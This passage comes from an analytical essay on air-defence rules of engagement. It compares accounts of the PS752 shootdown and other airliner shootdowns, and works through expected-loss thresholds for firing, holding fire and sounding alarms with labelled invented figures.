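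In Iran's account, the unit moved about 100 metres at 04:54, and an error left its direction system misaligned by 105 degrees. Binnie writes in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that an earlier Iranian report gave 107 degrees. World of Aviation reported that the aircraft was heading north-west at 309 degrees, but the unit showed its heading as 056 degrees. The aircraft therefore seemed to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

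He detected the aircraft at 06:13:56. Iran's investigators say that 23 seconds later he tried to report it to a coordination centre, which was supposed to verify targets and approve fire. The centre's recordings contained no such message. He received no reply and fired at 06:14:39, then fired again 30 seconds later.

### Where Canada disagrees with Iran

Canada's team accepted that the launcher was probably misaligned but not that this explained the shootdown. A wrong bearing would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or made a climb look like level flight. But the team did not know how accurately this unit displayed altitude, so it could not say how obvious the climb would have been. The unit's IFF might not have helped identify the aircraft, because some Russian equipment of this kind cannot read civil transponder signals.

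The team also thinks that the operator's commanders should have noticed the fault. Four airliners left the airport between the move at 04:54 and the departure of Flight 752, and each would probably have appeared in the wrong place. Iran says the unit was on standby until 06:07, which would explain why nobody noticed and would make Flight 752 the first airliner the operator saw after the move. Canada finds it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert was inactive for over an hour. If the unit was active, the commanders missed several warnings, but only Iran's records could show whether it was.

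Canada could not confirm that the operator tried to contact the centre. It found no evidence of jamming and considered an overloaded network or overworked staff plausible causes of any communication failure.

The two governments largely agree about authority to fire. Iran says it never delegated that authority to operators of individual launchers. Canada thinks Iran probably moved it to a lower level than usual during the alert, but is very unlikely to have given it to the operator. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada called Iran's scenario plausible in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), but pointed out that Iran had provided no evidence for it.

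If Iran's description is accurate, the operator would have spared the aircraft by following the rule. Like any battery that has lost contact with its commanders, his should have kept to the limits already in force. A requirement to ask permission works only if the crew treats no reply as a refusal, which is hard when an operator believes that a cruise missile will arrive before a reply does. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

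Experts told the Canadian team that the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance, according to *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a repost of a page from the Canadian report. The first missile took about 17 seconds to reach the aircraft, so he would have had to reconsider almost at once.

Iran and Canada disagree most about who was responsible. Iran's investigators concentrated on the operator and treated the rest of the military's conduct as outside their inquiry. Canada blames the senior officials who put missile units on high alert near an airport and kept the airspace open. Canada's argument is stronger here, because launchers can lose their alignment and networks can overload, and a plan that works only if neither happens is a poor way to protect an airport. Iran's military reviewed its risk assessment afterwards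 and still concluded that the flight had been safe to depart.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two cases against Iran. They filed the first at the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aircraft, and the second in January 2024 with the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the Court in April. By then, neither body had ruled on whether Iran broke the law.

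### Two cases in which the orders remain unclear

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022 for their part in bringing in and using the launcher. International investigators said in 2023 that they lacked the evidence to identify the crew or the person who ordered the launch. In May 2025 the ICAO Council nevertheless found that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis*. A state can therefore be held responsible even when nobody has established who held engagement authority or what rules the crew had.

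Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 came under fire near Grozny in Russia on 25 December 2024 and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. In October 2025 President Putin said Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft while air defences were fighting Ukrainian drones. He did not explain who had authorised the missile launches or under what conditions.

### Closing the airspace

Closing Tehran's airspace would have saved Flight 752. Controllers had stopped using four air routes near the Iraqi border by about 05:15, which shows that Iran was able to close airspace that night. Its military rated the risk of misidentification as high near the border but low for departures from Tehran. Yet the missile units around the airport were on the same alert, and nobody could predict where or when an American strike would come.

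A short delay on the ground would have saved Iran Air 655 too, but the crew of the Vincennes could not order one. Iran's military had previously warned the Bandar Abbas tower about fighting, but it did not do so this time, although one of its boats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter about half an hour before take-off. The gun battle started only four minutes before the airliner left, so a warning about it would have had to reach the tower quickly.

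Closing the airspace protects airliners even if the crew, the software and the communications all fail. But it disrupts travel, and a government may be reluctant to announce that it expects an attack. Closure also can't protect an aircraft already in the area unless controllers have a safe way to get it out.

### Civil flight data in the operations room

Iran's one precaution for departures from Tehran was to require military approval before an airliner started its engines. By Iran's account, a joint civil and military centre received the request for Flight 752 at 05:54, and the flight had clearance a minute later. Part of the military therefore knew of the flight about 19 minutes before the launcher's operator detected it. If that information had reached him, or an officer who could stop him, it might well have prevented the launch. Even then, because of the misalignment, the airliner would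 not have appeared where he expected it. A commander with a correct radar picture could have pointed out the discrepancy, provided the link to the launcher was working.

The Vincennes had a printed timetable of civil flights, which couldn't show that a flight was late and so may have made the airliner seem more suspicious. The tower had assigned the airliner code 6760 before take-off, and the cruiser's system was displaying the same code. A live message giving the flight number, code and actual departure time would have let the crew match the codes within seconds.

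That message might not have convinced the crew, since Crowe thought an attacker could imitate an airliner. But it would have confirmed that a real airliner had just taken off with that code, which would have been much better evidence than the code alone. Iran was unlikely to send such messages to an American warship during a battle. A third country's controllers might have passed them on, although those in Abu Dhabi had neither radar nor radio contact with this flight.

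### Warnings that pilots can hear

American ships sent Flight 655 five warnings on the military distress frequency, which an airliner would not normally monitor, and four on the civil distress frequency, 121.5 MHz. Some of the military warnings were addressed to an Iranian fighter. Most of the civil ones described an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, which the pilots might not have recognised as their own. The Sides included the transponder code in the last civil warning, but only about a minute before the launch.

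A 1987 notice had told pilots to listen to the distress frequencies. Nobody knows why this crew did not answer, and the inquiry did not have the cockpit recordings. The pilot was speaking to Bandar Abbas departure control at about the time Rogers decided to fire. A warning on the departure control frequency would very probably have reached him and might have saved the aircraft. The Vincennes could not switch in time because American ships in the Gulf each had only one suitable radio, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

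Warnings also carry risks. On 8 June 1988 USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised. A ship that sends its warning through the controller, or at least on the controller's frequency, is less likely to steer one airliner into another.

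A radio warning would hardly have helped Flight 752, because the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile. A notice to airlines before departure might have helped. The US aviation authority barred American carriers from Tehran's airspace two and a half hours before the flight, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list. Iran issued its own notices about the western routes only after the shootdown.

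A notice still leaves the airline to decide whether to change its flights. After the 1987 notice about the Gulf, few airlines changed their routes. Iran's investigators criticised Ukraine International Airlines for not following the news on social media, but also found that no other airline with departures that day had restricted its flights. The airlines did not know where the missile units were or how high the alert was, and the Iranian military had not told them.

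## How the choice of rules shifts the risk of error

Looser rules make an air defence crew less likely to let an attacker through but more likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft. A Defense Science Board (1996) report on telling friend from foe in combat plots this trade-off as a set of curves. A force that never fires causes no friendly fire but takes heavy losses from the enemy, while one that fires at everything kills many of its own people. Total casualties are lowest somewhere in between, so minimising them usually means accepting some friendly fire.

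The board put no numbers on the curves and admitted that a commander in a real battle doesn't have them. Invented numbers are still useful for seeing how much depends on how many attackers are in the air, which no crew controls.

### When a shot is worth taking

A crew looking at an uncertain track can make two errors. It can fire at a friendly or civilian aircraft (a wrong shot), or it can fail to fire at an attacker (a missed attack). Let p be the chance that the track is hostile, F the loss from a wrong shot, and M the loss that a right shot prevents. If the crew fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it holds fire, the expected loss is p × M. Firing is the better choice when:

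p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack and a wrong shot would be equally bad, the crew should fire only when the track is more likely than not to be hostile. If a missed attack would be nine times as bad, a 10 per cent chance is enough. If the track could be either an airliner carrying 150 people or a missile with 10 people in its path, the crew would need to be about 94 per cent sure it was a missile, counting only lives.

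Both losses are hard to estimate. M has to allow for interceptors that miss, since a shot that works half the time prevents only half the loss. F includes the aircraft and its crew, but the board also lists lost morale, weaker public support and forces that fight less aggressively because they fear another accident.

The formula is not a legal test. Under the standing rules of engagement, the question is whether the facts show a hostile act or hostile intent, and the public text of the rules gives no percentage. But the board thought that rules of engagement might include thresholds for the statistical evidence about a target's identity. Weapons free already works as a rough low threshold, and weapons tight as a rough high one.

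### A quiet day and a busy day

All the figures in this example are invented. A battery sees 1,000 friendly tracks a day and an average of 0.1 missiles a day, or one every ten days. It fires at every alarm that its rule lets through, and every shot hits. Its commander can choose among three rules:

- Broad classification criteria catch 95 per cent of missiles but misclassify one friendly track in 2,000.
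- Tight criteria catch 80 per cent of missiles and misclassify one friendly track in 50,000.
- Broad criteria with a short delay remove 90 per cent of the false alarms, because the track does something that gives it away, but lose 10 per cent of the true ones.

Under the broad criteria, the battery gets 0.095 true alarms a day and 0.5 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.095 / 0.595, or about 16 per cent. About five alarms in six are false because friendly tracks outnumber missiles by 10,000 to one. A crew that knows its system catches 95 per cent of missiles might find this hard to believe.

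| Rule, quiet day | Wrong shots | Missed missiles | Total errors | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 16% |
| Tight criteria | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Broad criteria with delay | 0.05 | 0.0145 | 0.0645 | 63% |

Tight criteria produce the fewest errors, about one every 25 days, while broad criteria produce one every two days. But the rule with the fewest errors may not be the best, because the errors may not be equally bad. If a missed missile is more than about five and a half times as bad as a wrong shot, the delay does better than the tight criteria. Firing at once on broad criteria does best only if a missed missile is more than about 47 times as bad.

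The decision rule can lead a crew to fire too soon because it compares firing with never firing and leaves out the option of taking a second look when there is time. If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold for firing is about a 9 per cent chance that the alarm is real. A crew whose alarm has a 16 per cent chance of being real would therefore fire at once, although it would do much better to wait if it had time. On a quiet day, only about one in 48 of the alarms removed by the delay is real.

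Now suppose that a war has started and 20 missiles a day arrive, with the same number of friendly tracks.

| Rule, busy day | Wrong shots | Missed missiles | Total errors | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Tight criteria | 0.02 | 4 | 4.02 | 99.9% |
| Broad criteria with delay | 0.05 | 2.9 | 2.95 | 99.7% |

The software is as accurate as before, but broad criteria now produce the fewest errors. An alarm that would probably have been false on the quiet day is now almost certainly real. Tight criteria let through three more missiles a day and save only about one friendly aircraft every two days.

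With 1,000 friendly tracks a day, tight criteria produce the fewest errors when there are fewer than about 0.55 missiles a day, broad criteria when there are more than about 4.7, and the delay when the number is in between. The Iraq war of 2003 was much closer to the quiet day. The Defense Science Board's later figures imply roughly 1,400 coalition sorties a day and one missile engagement every three days. Because about 60 Patriot batteries were covering the same airspace, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

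A commander who has to keep one rule will do badly on either quiet days or busy ones. In a campaign of 95 quiet days and five busy ones, broad criteria would produce about 55 errors, tight criteria 24 and the delay 21. Using tight criteria on quiet days and broad criteria on busy ones would produce about 11. The 1996 report likewise concluded that nobody can set rules of engagement permanently, because they depend on the kind of conflict, whose territory it is in, how many civilians are nearby and what equipment allies have.

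### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes often share a cause. On USS Gettysburg, faulty identification equipment affected every jet coming home that night. An average of one wrong shot every two days could mean 19 days without any and then ten in a single evening. A delay would hardly help that evening, because the crew would only be looking at the same bad data again.

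In the busy-day example, the missiles also arrive one at a time. If all 20 came within a few minutes, a delay would let through far more than 10 per cent of them, and the battery might run out of ready interceptors. Hawley favours automatic fire in this situation.

An enemy that learns which flight profiles the criteria cover can also send something that flies differently, and the 80 per cent figure then falls.

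The hardest problem may be that nobody knows the error rates. To be 95 per cent confident that the software misclassifies fewer than one friendly track in 50,000, testers would need to see it classify about 150,000 friendly tracks without a mistake. At 1,000 tracks a day, that would take five months, and a software update or a new type of aircraft could make the result obsolete. Douer and Meyer's model has the same weakness, since it assumes that conditions don't change.

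### Harm on the ground in Bahrain

Both errors concern the target, but an interceptor can also injure people on the ground. Before dawn on 9 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Bahrain and US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone.

In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) examined a video of a missile flying low across the night sky and traced its path from a Patriot site about seven kilometres away to the damaged streets. They concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that it was an interceptor from an American-operated battery. The site had held Patriots since at least 2009, and Bahrain had none of its own before 2024.

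Military Times' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026) reports that three outside specialists found no reason to dispute this. Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but said it had hit an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives. Neither government had produced evidence of a drone when the article appeared.

Lewis and colleagues considered four explanations. They thought it most plausible that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and the second malfunctioned. Their evidence was that the first left a steep exhaust trail while the second flew low towards the houses. The interceptor could also have hit a real drone, or the battery could have fired at a false radar return. They thought it least likely that the interceptor missed a drone, which then happened to explode over the same streets.

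If the second interceptor malfunctioned, the decision to fire may have been sound. Firing two interceptors at each target makes a hit more likely, but it also doubles the number of missiles that can fail over a town. If the battery hit a real drone, there was no error under the two-error model, even though 32 people were hurt. Lewis and colleagues call firing at such a low target over a residential area "irresponsible", whether the target was real or a false return.

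The decision rule can include this harm. If any shot, right or wrong, causes an expected loss G on the ground, firing is better when:

p > (F + G) / (F + M)

In the earlier case, a missed attack is nine times as bad as a wrong shot, so the threshold is 10 per cent. If the expected harm on the ground is three times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If the expected harm on the ground is as bad as a missed attack, the crew shouldn't fire even if it is sure that the track is hostile.

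A PAC-2, the older type of Patriot interceptor, may do about as much damage if it explodes just above the rooftops as an Iranian Shahed-136 drone would have done. Lewis and colleagues estimate that the PAC-2's warhead holds around 50 kilograms of explosive and that the drone's whole warhead weighs the same. Firing makes more sense if the drone is heading for a target where a hit would do more harm than hitting a house, and there was an oil refinery on the same island that Iran attacked that night.

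### Holding fire at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. A day later, Baldor and Madhani (2024), citing two unnamed officials, reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* that nobody had tried to shoot the drone down, possibly because the defenders mistook it for an American drone returning to the base at the same time.

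The Army's later inquiry found a more complicated explanation, according to a Washington Post account that Stars and Stripes (2025) republished. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team and its best camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat, and four minutes later it exploded among the living quarters. Members of the team told investigators that they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The radars could not classify an object as a drone.

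So the team does not seem to have held fire to avoid hitting a friendly aircraft. It is also unclear what it could have fired. Early reports mentioned Coyote, a small interceptor missile, but The Intercept (2024) noted that the Army had not confirmed that the base had any. According to the later account, the base had only electronic systems for disabling or diverting drones. Four months before the attack, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down, because the only one available was needed for training in the United States.

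The team could have done the most good by waking people up and sending them to the bunkers. The decision rule applies to an alarm as well as to a shot, and the only harm from a false alarm is some lost sleep. If that harm is one five-hundredth of the harm that a timely warning would prevent, the team should sound the alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.2 per cent. An unknown object heading for the base would easily have met that standard, especially since an intelligence report about 90 minutes earlier had warned of plans for a drone attack. The threshold can't stay that low every night, though, because people will eventually stop going to the bunkers if birds keep setting off false alarms.

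Authority was also part of the problem. An enlisted leader, not an officer, was in charge of the night shift, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". A crew that hesitates to sound an alarm is unlikely to order fire. The attack on USS Stark in 1987 is a clearer example of the harm that holding fire can cause, because that ship's crew had weapons to use.

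Defenders can also make the opposite error and shoot down a friendly drone. Fortune (2026) reported that a US military laser brought down an American border-protection drone in February 2026, and Senator Tammy Duckworth called for an independent investigation. Attacks are rare over the United States, so defenders there who followed a rule loose enough to have saved Tower 22 would mostly shoot down friendly or harmless drones.

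### What each choice trades away

Commanders and designers can shift the balance between the two errors in at least eight ways. The table compares each with its obvious alternative. For example, it compares waiting briefly before firing with firing at once.

| Choice | Error it reduces | Error it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fitted to the local threat | Wrong shots at friends that fly like weapons the enemy doesn't have | Missed attacks by weapons nobody knew it had |
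| Automatic fire for missiles only, in place of approval for every shot | Missed missiles | Wrong shots at aircraft that the software labels as missiles |
| Authority held at a higher level | Wrong shots at flights that headquarters knows about | Missed attacks while the crew waits for an answer |
| A short delay | Wrong shots at tracks that soon look harmless | Missed attacks that leave little time |
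| Weapons free in a small zone | Missed attacks on the site inside it | Wrong shots at aircraft that stray in |
| Safe corridors | Wrong shots at friends that follow them | Missed attackers that follow them too |
| Holding fire when communications or IFF fail | Wrong shots at friends that nobody can identify | Missed attacks, above all if the enemy caused the failure |
| A quick return to tight rules after an attack | Wrong shots at friends once the danger has passed | Missed attacks in a second wave |

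Some of these choices reduce one error only by increasing the other. Others give the crew better information, so they can reduce wrong shots with almost no increase in the other error. The 1996 report focused mainly on these. It argued that better identification reduces friendly fire however strict the rules are, so a commander can loosen them and also lose fewer people to the enemy.

If the intelligence is good, fitting the criteria to the local threat can prevent wrong shots with little added risk of missing an attack, because removing a weapon that the enemy doesn't have makes no real threat harder to detect. The criteria that the British Tornado met in 2003 were too broad, and the missile crew's training had the same fault. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) note that it concentrated on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq. But commanders may be tempted to narrow the criteria too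 far, because every wrong shot leads to an inquiry, whereas nobody will notice that the criteria are too narrow until something unexpected gets through.

Limiting automatic fire to missiles works best when the criteria for what counts as a missile are narrow, because the limit does not protect an aircraft that the software has misclassified as a missile.

The effect of moving authority up to headquarters depends on what the crew may do when it gets no answer. If the crew needs approval to fire, it must hold fire until an answer comes, so a broken radio leads to missed attacks. If headquarters has only a veto, a broken radio leads to wrong shots instead, because the crew may fire unless told not to. On the invented busy day, all 20 missiles would get through if the crew needed approval and every answer came too late.

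A delay helps only if new information can arrive during it and someone examines that information, and the launcher standby of 2003 did not ensure this. Waiting also means engaging the target at shorter range. In DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999), Major Bill McKean, an Army cavalry officer, explained that American weapons could kill from farther away than soldiers could identify a target. A soldier who waited until he was sure therefore lost that advantage. McKean was talking about infantry and tanks, but a missile battery has a similar problem. If it waits for its last chance to launch, it has no time to fire again if the first interceptor misses.

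Zones and corridors are meant to let commanders treat an aircraft's position as evidence of its identity. *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?*, a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that fear of friendly fire was the main limit on using fighters and air defence missiles in the same area. It also argued that a reliable way to prevent such accidents would make new tactics possible. Until then, commanders can keep the two apart, with missiles free to fire in one zone and fighters in the next. The danger then moves to the boundaries, which an aircraft can cross in seconds and where, according to the 1996 report, the most serious friendly-fire problems tend to occur.

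Corridors work only if the pilot and the battery have the same plan. *Who Goes There* describes how the US Navy and Air Force struggled in the 1991 Gulf War to send each other the air tasking order, the document that sets out planned flights. Their radios were not always compatible, and the orders were so long that they were slow to send. Changing the corridors often would keep an enemy from learning them, but more friendly pilots would then fly an outdated route. A pilot with a damaged aircraft may be unable to follow any route.

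### When equipment fails or the attack ends

The right default after an IFF failure depends on whose equipment has failed. If one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer a query and no attacker answers, a missing reply makes the odds that a track is hostile 50 times higher. If the battery's own interrogator is broken, a missing reply is no evidence either way.

When the battery's own IFF fails, it makes sense to hold fire on aircraft unless something else shows that they are attacking. Ballistic missiles need a separate default because they don't answer IFF anyway, so the crew loses almost no information it would have used against them. Separate defaults for aircraft and missiles would also suit a battery that has lost contact with its headquarters, although that loss is more serious because early warning of missiles may come over the same links. A rule to hold fire after any failure would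 also give the enemy an easy way to silence a battery by jamming it.

It is harder for a commander to tell that an attack has ended than that a radio has failed. In the invented campaign, a commander who kept the broad criteria for ten days too long would shoot down about five more friendly aircraft and stop almost no extra missiles. But a commander who returns to tight rules early will look reckless if another salvo arrives that night. CNA's *Bahrain says Iranian attack hits industrial facility as air defences intercept attacks* (2026) reported new interceptions in November, more than eight months after the Mahazza explosion, so a battery commander in Bahrain could have returned to tight rules in good faith and found them wrong again.

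Commanders can also overcorrect the rules after an accident. According to the 1996 report, interest in friendly fire rises after an accident and then fades. American commanders stressed the duty to fire after the attack on the Stark, and took away Patriot's authority to fire after its second friendly-fire shootdown in 2003. Both times, they guarded against the error that had just killed people, which was not necessarily the more likely error in the weeks ahead.

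Looser rules could expire automatically, as advance permission for automatic fire should, perhaps 12 hours after the last confirmed launch. If everyone forgets to renew them, the battery returns to tighter rules and might miss the first missile of a new attack. Without an expiry time, the looser rules stay in place until someone remembers to change them, and in the example a friendly aircraft is lost every two days under those rules.
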